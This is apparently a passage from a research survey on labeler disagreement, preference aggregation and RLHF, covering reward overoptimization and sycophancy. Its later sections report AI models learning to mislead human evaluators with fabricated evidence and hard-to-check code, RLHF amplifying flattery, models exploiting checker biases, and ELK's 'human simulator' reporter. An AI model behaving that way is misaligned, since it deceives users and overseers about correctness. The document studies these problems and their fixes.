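A few verified labels, which Li and Cai call anchors, can supply information that agreement can't. In their two worlds, a developer could multiply each verified answer by u and average the results. The average tends toward ½ in World 1 and −½ in World 2. With 100 examples, its standard error is 0.1, so the developer is very unlikely to confuse the two worlds. Choosing the weights this way adds about 0.01 to the expected error, compared with 0.25 for equal weights.

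In general, choosing weights for m supervisors requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown numbers, and the expected loss is inversely proportional to the number of verified labels, regardless of how many features the student uses. Deciding whether a student will improve on its supervisor takes many verified labels when the two are close, because halving the difference between them quadruples the number needed. In Li and Cai's simulations, making that decision for every supervisor with a 10% chance of any mistake took about 100 verified labels when the question was the same for all the supervisors. When the questions were unrelated, the number rose from 175 for two supervisors to 749 for 256.

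These results apply only to students that learn linearly from their labels, and all the experiments use synthetic data. Hossain and colleagues tested a similar approach on real data, using about 100 trusted labels to choose among four ways of combining models' votes. This procedure chose a plain majority vote on all eight sets of factual questions. The trusted labels were useful for checking the method but didn't make it more accurate.

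Verified labels also take up labelers' time. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Ihler and Steyvers (2013) studied control questions, whose answers the researchers know. Each one improves the estimate of a labeler's reliability but leaves less time for questions whose answers are unknown.

The developers also need to verify both disputed examples and some on which all the labelers agree. With labelers A, B and C, checking five of the disputed examples would show that C was right on all five. If each side were equally likely to be right, that would happen only 3% of the time. But checking disputes can't reveal a mistake that all three labelers make. If 5% of the answers they agree on are wrong, a random sample of 60 of those answers has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. Rare problems need larger samples. If a type of example makes up 1% of the data, a random sample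 of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of that type.

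## What should a model learn when labelers want different things?

Verified labels can settle a disagreement only if one answer is correct. When labelers want different things, someone has to decide whose preferences count and by how much. Developers who pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward make that decision by default. The reward tends to favor what most people slightly prefer over what a minority badly needs.

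### Disagreement that more votes don't remove

Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible, as opposed to errors. One way to separate the two is to collect many labels per example. If people only made random slips around one true answer, their ratings should form a single bell curve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* tested this on 496 pairs of sentences, with an average of 39 ratings each. People moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. Most pairs had only one cluster of ratings, but 20% had a substantial second cluster, and allowing for extra clusters generally improved predictions of held-out ratings. In one of the pairs with two clusters, the answer depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful.

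In a separate test, people agreed less when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.41 when they saw single sentences to 0.56 when they saw the whole paragraph. Some of that increase may be noise, because longer texts are more tiring to judge.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, 2020) collected 100 new labels per example. They screened labelers with an entry test, which about 40% failed, and later mixed in easy examples to catch careless work. Two of their three sets contained only examples whose majority label had won three of the original five votes. With the new labels, the majority label changed for 25% of the examples in one of those two sets and 32% in the other.

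Two of the examples show why five votes weren't enough to tell whether a disagreement would last. Three of the five original labelers thought a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones thought the description left it open. Three of the five also thought a person gliding with a parachute must be "falling to safety", and the new labelers split 50 to 50 on that one.

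### Asking labelers for their reasons

Some of the labels in a split vote may be errors. To check for these, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked four labelers to judge 500 sentence pairs and write a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same labelers reviewed all 1,933 reasons, including their own, with the names removed.

The labelers stood by 88.6% of their own reasons. The study counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it withdrew their reason, and 37.6% of the sentence pairs had at least one such label. Removing the withdrawn labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The average number of different labels per pair fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, so most of the variation remained.

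Withdrawing a label doesn't prove it was wrong, because labelers had read the other reasons and may have been persuaded by them. One labeler decided that a price "as low as 5 or 6 cents" contradicts the claim that something can cost as much as $5. That labeler later rejected this reason, but two of the other three accepted it.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed these reviews and concluded that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between people. In their statistical model, reviewers varied about as much (a standard deviation of 1.08) as sentence pairs did (0.97), but this could be because some reviewers were stricter than others. Certain people also consistently accepted each other's reasons, which is better evidence of different views, but that effect was smaller (0.48) and came from only four people. Chew and colleagues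 call their results evidence rather than proof, since two people can also agree because they use the same careless shortcut.

### What a single reward represents

Suppose a chatbot can give response A or response B. The numbers below show how much each group of users would benefit, assuming that benefits to different people can be compared:

| | Benefit to 60% of users | Benefit to the other 40% | Average benefit |
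|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Response B | 5 | 10 | 7.0 |

If everyone chooses the response that helps them more, 60% choose A. A Bradley-Terry reward model then scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and RLHF makes A more likely. The reward model agrees with a random labeler 60% of the time, while two labelers agree only 52% of the time. It has reached the noise ceiling by predicting the majority, but it favors A, whose average benefit is about half of B's.

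More comparisons wouldn't help, because the choices would be the same if the 60% strongly preferred A and the 40% slightly preferred B. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Its example is a college advice chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but could be very costly for the students who need the money.

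With more than two responses, a single reward doesn't always match the majority's preference either. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule based on each response's average win rate against the others. This happens because each response has only one score for all its comparisons. Training settles when the response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by average win rate.

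Now add a response C to the example. The 60% prefer A to B and B to C, while the 40% prefer B to C and C to A:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Response B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Response C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest reward, and the model predicts that 58% of labelers prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. B also has the higher average benefit, but this is a coincidence, because the reward changed only when C was added to the comparisons. Labelers can also exploit this. If the 60% who prefer A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and A would have the highest reward.

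The result assumes that labelers compare every pair of responses equally often and that the reward model can give each response any score. Neither condition holds exactly in practice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, pooling does rank responses by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Random labeling mistakes can fit that description, but differences in benefit don't when a grant matters enormously to some students and not at all to others.

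### What the alternatives optimize

Other training methods keep more of the disagreement, but each leaves a decision to the developer:

| Method | What it optimizes | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Matching the share of labelers who choose each label | What to do about a comment that 40% find toxic |
| One prediction per labeler | Matching each person's own labels | Whose predictions to use |
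| Chosen juries | Matching each person's labels, then combining a selected group | Who is on the jury |
| Rewards with a distribution | Explaining choices with a range of scores for each response | How much weight to give the low scores |
| Group-aware objectives | The reward of particular groups, such as the worst-off | Which groups count and how to compare them |

A soft label is a set of proportions, such as 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic", that the model learns to predict. Predicting each labeler's answer separately keeps more information, because developers can combine the answers into proportions but can't recover individual answers from proportions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, had a separate task for each approach. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a language model given examples in its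 prompt could predict individual labelers' answers, and that combining these predictions gave competitive soft labels.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose which labelers' predicted ratings count. Its model predicts how each labeler in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, for example one with more members of groups that often face harassment online, and the system draws matching labelers and combines their predicted ratings. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

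The model's average error in predicting individual jurors was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same answer. Modeling individuals even reduced the error in predicting the combined label, from 0.41 to 0.27. A jury's decision still depends on its predicted votes, which tend to be least accurate for frequent dissenters, often the people a developer would add to the jury.

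Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the single score with a distribution. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a labeler prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s suggests that something missing from the data, such as the labeler's identity or instructions, affects how people judge the response.

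They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labelers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. On prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the comparisons preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Another version of their method, which assigns a probability to each of several possible scores, did worse when they used its average score (32.1%). When they used a score near the bottom of each response's distribution, the rate fell to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was then 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Scoring this cautiously suits safety, but in other settings it could let a few people's objections block a response that most users want.

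Group-aware methods such as MaxMin-RLHF aim to raise the reward of the group that gets the least. In the two-response example, that would select B, because its worst-off group gets 5, compared with 0 under A. But the table supplied those benefits. A reward model fitted to one group's comparisons instead measures how consistently the group's members choose. Both groups here are unanimous, so the slight preference would look as strong as the intense one. Even with reliable measures of intensity, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

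### Can language models predict how people will split?

If language models could predict the spread of human answers, developers wouldn't need to collect many labels for every example. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this ability on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which had learned to reason by solving problems with checkable answers, with RLHF models built on the same base models.

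On examples where people were closely split, the R1 models made better predictions in only 18% of the comparisons. Asking the RLHF models to reason step by step usually helped them, so reasoning itself didn't seem to be the problem. In a sample of answers that Ni and colleagues read, the R1 models usually assumed everyone would apply the instructions the same way, while the RLHF models considered people's different backgrounds. These are early 2025 models, so newer ones may behave differently.

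Increasing model size improved predictions of the majority label more reliably than predictions of how people split. Asking a model what percentage of people would choose a label predicted the split better than sampling ten answers and counting them, but sampling was better at finding the majority. A developer who picks a model or a prompt for its accuracy against majority labels may therefore get worse predictions of how people split.

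Even the best of these language models had trouble recognizing contested chatbot comparisons. Its predicted proportions were off by an average of 18 percentage points. Always answering 50% would have been off by at most 17, because Ni and colleagues selected examples where the minority was between a third and a half of labelers.

A much smaller model trained on human labels was off by only 9 points on the same comparisons, but on a random sample its predictions had almost no correlation (0.003) with how much people disagreed. It may have predicted close to an even split every time. On most of the hate speech and emotion tests, where small trained models also beat the prompted ones, the trained models' predictions did track disagreement, so human labels were still useful for those tests.

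### When several answers are acceptable

Forcing people to choose between responses can also make them appear to disagree when they would accept either one. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia whether chatbot responses were acceptable. Each of 107 prompts had three responses and three raters. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority of the raters. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards answers that are valid from different cultural or practical perspectives. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

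The 79% figure is weak evidence for that explanation. The raters accepted 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, a majority would have accepted a given response 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses accepted by a majority. Some of the raters' written reasons do describe coherent perspectives, but Chua and colleagues present only a few examples.

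In 70% of cases in the study, a rater accepted more than one of the three responses to a prompt, so people often don't need a single winner. If a rater must choose between two acceptable responses, the label records which one they preferred but not that both were acceptable. RLHF won't necessarily eliminate the response that lost. If two responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy under the KL penalty keeps their relative probabilities the same as before training. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so their data can't show how often acceptable responses would disappear.

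### Should developers keep the disagreement or settle it?

The best argument for keeping individual labels is that combining them can't be undone. A developer who keeps every labeler's answer can calculate a majority, a soft label or a jury's decision later. Plank therefore urges researchers to release individual labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset. Plank also points out that most papers on learning from disagreement still test their models against a single correct label, which can hide the benefit of these methods.

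But many systems have to make a single decision. If 40% of labelers want a comment removed, a moderator still has to either remove it or leave it up. Users can reasonably expect that decision not to depend on which labelers happened to see similar posts. A written rule can provide that consistency, and users can read it and object to it.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe an old version of this argument, in which some language researchers wanted precise definitions of what follows from a sentence and others wanted people to judge naturally. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski prefer natural judgments because they want models to draw the inferences that people draw in daily life. That reason doesn't apply to a content policy, whose purpose is to make clear to people what is allowed.

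Letting experts decide makes sense when labelers disagree because they lack knowledge, as they might with a medical scan. It is less convincing when the experts disagree too. Gordon and colleagues cite a misinformation study in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the links they reviewed. Letting one of them decide would make the labels consistent, but it wouldn't show that the chosen expert was right.

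Chew and colleagues suggest looking at where the disagreement comes from. They say developers should improve the examples and instructions if the same examples confuse everyone, but keep the differences if people disagree in stable ways. This is a sensible starting point, but stable differences aren't always worth keeping, since people can also disagree consistently because they learned different guidelines or because some of them lack expertise.

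If labelers are supposed to apply a rule, their departures from it are errors, so a model that agrees with them more than they agree with one another may be applying the rule better than they do. The people responsible for the rule can check this by deciding a sample of cases themselves. If the labels record what people want, there is no such check, and the fairest test is how well the model serves each group of users.

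## What does training reward when labelers share the same mistakes?

It rewards a model for making those mistakes too. Suppose labelers compare 1,000 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair is actually better. On 800 ordinary pairs, 85% of labelers pick the better answer. On 200 misleading pairs, 70% pick the worse one because it is longer or sounds more confident. A labeler and two models would do as follows:

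| | Matches a fresh label | Picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| A random labeler | 71% | 74% |
| A model that always picks the better answer | 74% | 100% |
| A model that always picks the majority's answer | 82% | 80% |

Both models agree with labelers more than labelers agree with one another, and both are right more often than a typical labeler. But training favors the model that copies the majority, even though that model is wrong on every misleading pair.

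A poor model can still match many more labels by getting better at the task. Correcting a mistake on an ordinary pair raises its chance of matching a fresh label from 15% to 85%, while adopting the popular mistake on a misleading pair raises it from 30% to 70%. Once the model gets every ordinary pair right, it can match more labels only by getting misleading pairs wrong.

The score doesn't show when a model reaches that point. A model that gets every ordinary pair right and half the misleading ones scores 78% and is 90% accurate. A model that gets all the misleading pairs wrong, along with about 7% of the ordinary ones, also scores 78% but is only 74% accurate.

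Reducing random error in the labels increases the advantage of copying the labelers' shared mistakes. If developers replace single labels with the majority of three, the model that is always right scores 79% and the one that copies the majority scores 91%. The gap between them grows from 8 points to 11.

### Reporting what is true or predicting the labeler

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes these two policies using an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defenses, and part of it predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and judge whether the diamond is safe. Some actions could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video looks fine. To predict that video, the system must somehow represent the tampering, so developers would like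 to ask it what really happened.

They train a "reporter", an added part of the model that can use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that fit such data:

- The **direct translator** converts what the predictor has worked out about the vault into human terms and reports it.
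- The **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

A model that answers correctly and one that simulates the human labeler give the same answers whenever the labeler would be right, so correct labels don't favor either one. If people mislabel even one training example, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake. In the 1,000-pair example, the 200 mislabeled pairs favor it.

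Training loss doesn't fully determine what a model learns, though. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate the predictor's internal state into answers, since that state already represents the situation. But simulating a person may take less computation if the predictor's model of the world is far more complicated than a person's.

Developers could try to favor truthful answers by changing what they reward. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A reporter that uses only the video should do badly on this measure. But a reporter could also use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the things a person might believe, which would make its answers vary a lot without making them any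 truer.

These worst-case arguments show that a training method could produce a human simulator, not that it usually would. In the 1,000-pair example, "pick the better answer" explains most of the labels, and a model may learn it first. Predicting the labelers' mistakes on new pairs takes an extra rule. That rule is easy to learn if the worse answer is longer in every misleading pair, but there is no such rule to learn if the misleading pairs have nothing visible in common. A model is therefore most likely to copy mistakes tied to a simple feature.

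### What models pick up from labelers

An early example comes from SNLI and MultiNLI, two natural language inference datasets for which crowd workers received a sentence and a label and wrote a second sentence to fit. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence. It should have done little better than guessing, which gets about a third of the labels right, but it got 67% right on SNLI and 53% on MultiNLI, partly because workers often wrote a contradiction by adding a negative word.

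The labels in that case were mostly correct, but the workers' habits gave models a shortcut to predicting them. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva et al., 2019) found that models did better when the input identified the worker who wrote each example, and often did worse on examples by workers who weren't in the training data. A test set written by the same workers as the training data would hide that drop.

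Preference data has similar shortcuts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite responses to 100 questions so that the two versions of each response differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored it.

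On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the three people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. Some of this is noise, because the majority of three people is close to random when opinion is evenly divided. But the errors were also systematic, since the reward models tended to choose the option with more of a feature (an average correlation of +0.36), while people slightly favored the one with less (−0.12).

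Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked at 2,500 examples from the data used to train these reward models. When only one response used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have greatly amplified this slight preference for jargon. This differs somewhat from copying a shared mistake. People who saw jargon in isolation didn't favor it as the models did, so new labels on pairs that isolate jargon could correct the reward model.

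Labelers' preference for flattery is closer to a shared mistake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues (2023) that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities. A labeler may find such a response more supportive, or may share the user's mistaken belief.

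To see whether reward models have learned this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest.

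### From a 70% preference to a 97% habit

RLHF can turn a modest preference among labelers into something a language model does almost every time. Under the KL penalty, the policy with the highest objective gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the language model starts out giving either answer in a pair half the time, and the reward model has learned the labelers' vote shares exactly. The better answer then leads by 1.73 on ordinary pairs, and the worse answer leads by 0.85 on misleading ones. Lowering β has this effect:

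| β | Better answer on ordinary pairs | Better answer on misleading pairs | Better answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 85% | 30% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 16% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 3% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 100% | under 0.1% | 80% |

The average reward rises in every row. Overall accuracy rises until β is around 0.4, then falls because the small gains on ordinary pairs no longer make up for the losses on misleading ones. A developer watching overall accuracy would see very little change, even though a user who asks the misleading kind of question would almost always get the worse answer.

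Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses to a prompt that agree with a user's false belief. RLHF changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average among correcting responses, and Z is the average over all responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Because the exponential gives so much weight to high rewards, a few flattering responses with very high scores can be enough, even if the typical correction scores better than the typical flattery.

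The researchers checked the direction of the effect with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less often on prompts where it favored correction. Optimization therefore strengthened both the good and the bad tendencies of the reward.

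The LessWrong discussion of *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al* argues that a flawed reward doesn't automatically produce a policy that exploits the flaw, because rewards reinforce only the computations a model carries out. The factor p(1 − p) supports this for strange behavior that a model would almost never try, since p is then close to 0. If a model never agrees with false beliefs, for example, p is 0 and there is nothing to reinforce. The argument is much weaker for longer answers, confident wording and flattery, which language models already produce often.

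### Random noise weakens a reward, and bias redirects it

Two rewards with the same error rate can have very different effects. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers used in reinforcement learning, points out that a model can learn to trigger errors that depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword, but not random ones.

Suppose a checker gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest, and it randomly accepts 16% of wrong answers and rejects 16% of right ones. A right answer then scores 0.84 on average and a wrong one 0.16. As with random label noise, the signal is weaker but still favors right answers.

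Now suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer whenever it contains a certain confident phrase, and only then, and that 16% of wrong answers contain it. The error rate is the same as before, but a wrong answer with the phrase always gets a reward of 1, while right answers average 0.84. The model can now raise its reward by using the phrase more often rather than by being right more often. As it uses the phrase more, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts climbs from 16% toward 100%, so an error rate that developers measured before training no longer applies.

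The labelers in the 1,000-pair example make both kinds of error. Their slips on ordinary pairs weaken the reward for the better answer. On misleading pairs, they share a preference for length, which the language model can exploit by writing longer answers.

### Reward overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimize harder against an imperfect reward. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored the outputs.

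The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the score from the smaller reward model kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score closely followed these curves, where a and b are constants fitted to each setup:

- Best-of-n sampling: d(a − bd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked at a larger d and reached a higher value. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance.

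The KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but at a given distance from that model, the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

Random noise alone doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both with normal distributions and averages of zero. Among responses with a learned reward of s, the average true quality is

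s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise has half the variance of true quality, responses with a learned reward of 3 have an average quality of 2, and those with a learned reward of 6 average 4. Average quality is lower than the reward, but still rises as the reward rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline in quality to the reward model's errors on responses unlike those in its training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in that data, so the reward model keeps giving higher scores to longer answers, even when they are far too long.

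Recent work by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asks how far developers can safely optimize with a given amount of data. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly

σ√(2 × min(K, log(pM))),

where σ is how much responses vary in quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 1,000, a KL divergence above about 7 can't add anything. Raising pM to 100,000 moves that point only to about 11.5.

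They tested the effect of the amount of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added a little less than the one before. The curve kept this shape when they added random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser. Most of those changes probably did little harm, because the noise was most likely to flip comparisons between responses of similar quality.

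Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The results follow the same curve as those from reinforcement learning. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't stop the decline in win rate, and may have made it worse.

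These experiments all treat the judge's score as the truth, so none of them includes labelers who share a mistake. Gao and colleagues point out that a mismatch between labels and what people actually want is another source of overoptimization. In a real project, developers could stop training when labelers' approval peaks and still have trained past the point where the answers were most accurate.

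### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the answers and programs people approved were correct.

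The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model built from people's judgements on this task, and another with a general reward model built from chatbot comparisons. For programming, they didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model. Their evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to evaluate each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to evaluate each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which responses came from the model after RLHF.

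| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so they had not become careless. The trained models made up more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

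The programming task closely resembles the 1,000-pair example. The reward based on two easy tests correlated with the evaluators' judgements at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. Actual correctness correlated with their judgements at only 0.49. Anyone choosing a reward by how well it matched these evaluators would have picked the easy tests over actual correctness. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

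*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts, raises a serious objection to the question-answering results. It reports that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. The language model usually couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't have checked whether it had, so persuasive writing was the main way to earn more reward.

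The critique reran the setting with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. With the newer model but without the full passage, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the passages. The critique didn't repeat the human evaluation, the setting with the task-specific reward or the programming experiment, where the code cut short about 30% of the problem descriptions.

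In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate a person without time to check a long article. Their paper didn't explain this and presents the setup as ordinary RLHF, so its numbers are weak evidence of how often well-run RLHF misleads people, though better evidence of what happens when the judge can't check an answer. People did approve more wrong answers from the models trained this way, and the rerun suggests that giving the judge the missing information can reverse the result.

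### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons. Shared mistakes make this measure unreliable. In the 1,000-pair example, a reward model that is always right scores 74%, while one that copies the majority scores 82%. Even if every test label were correct, the most accurate reward model wouldn't always be the best one to train with.

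Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses. How fast a language model learns depends on how far apart it scores the responses that the model actually writes. Suppose a language model writes responses P and Q equally often and almost never writes response J. Q is the best and J is the worst:

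| | Score for J | Score for P | Score for Q | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 3 of 3 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 |

At the start of training, the push toward Q is proportional to the gap between Q and P. That gap is 0.01 for reward model 1 and 1 for reward model 2, so reward model 2 improves the policy about 100 times as fast, even though it is less accurate. Its mistake about J hardly matters, because the language model almost never writes J.

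Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the variance of the rewards across the language model's own responses. They prove that when the variance is low, true quality must improve slowly, however accurate the reward model is. In an extreme case, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. The proof for this case assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response, but variance had the same effect in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some of these experiments, training on a substitute reward worked better than training on the true one.

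The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained. A different language model might write J often, which would make reward model 2's mistake matter a great deal. Developers should therefore measure a reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores on responses from the model they plan to train. High variance speeds up learning even when the behavior being rewarded is wrong. For example, a reward model that scores flattery much higher than other responses has high variance, and a language model trained with it would learn to flatter sooner, so developers shouldn't seek high variance for its own sake.

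### How far do the fixes work?

One common fix is to pause RLHF, collect new comparisons of the model's latest responses and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would raise the final gold score by b × d × log k. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. New labels can correct a reward model that has misjudged unfamiliar responses, but they can't help if labelers prefer the same misleading answers each time.

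Developers can also target a bias they already know about. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither response had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected response and trained the reward models on the new pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Disagreement dropped by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. For flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already favored flattery less than people did and the training widened that gap.

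The flattery result shows a problem with this measure. If people like flattery too much, a reward model that scores it lower will disagree with them more, so we can't tell from the figures whether training overcorrected or made the reward model better than its labelers.

In some projects, the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses, and that person is likely to share any false belief in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues suggest using separate labelers instead. They conjecture that this would reduce flattery, but they haven't tested it. Separate labelers wouldn't help with misconceptions that most people hold.

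They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep RLHF from increasing it. In the table of β values above, the penalty would subtract 0.85 from the reward of the worse answer on misleading pairs. The language model would then give the better answer on those pairs 50% of the time, as it did before training, so the penalty doesn't teach it which answer is right.

Other researchers have found that penalizing agreement reduces flattery in best-of-N sampling. This method requires an agreement detector, and a language model may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses, such as by describing the evidence selectively. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive applies only when the user is wrong, so developers have to know which beliefs are false, and labelers who share those beliefs can't tell them.

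## Can a strong model learn from a weaker supervisor?

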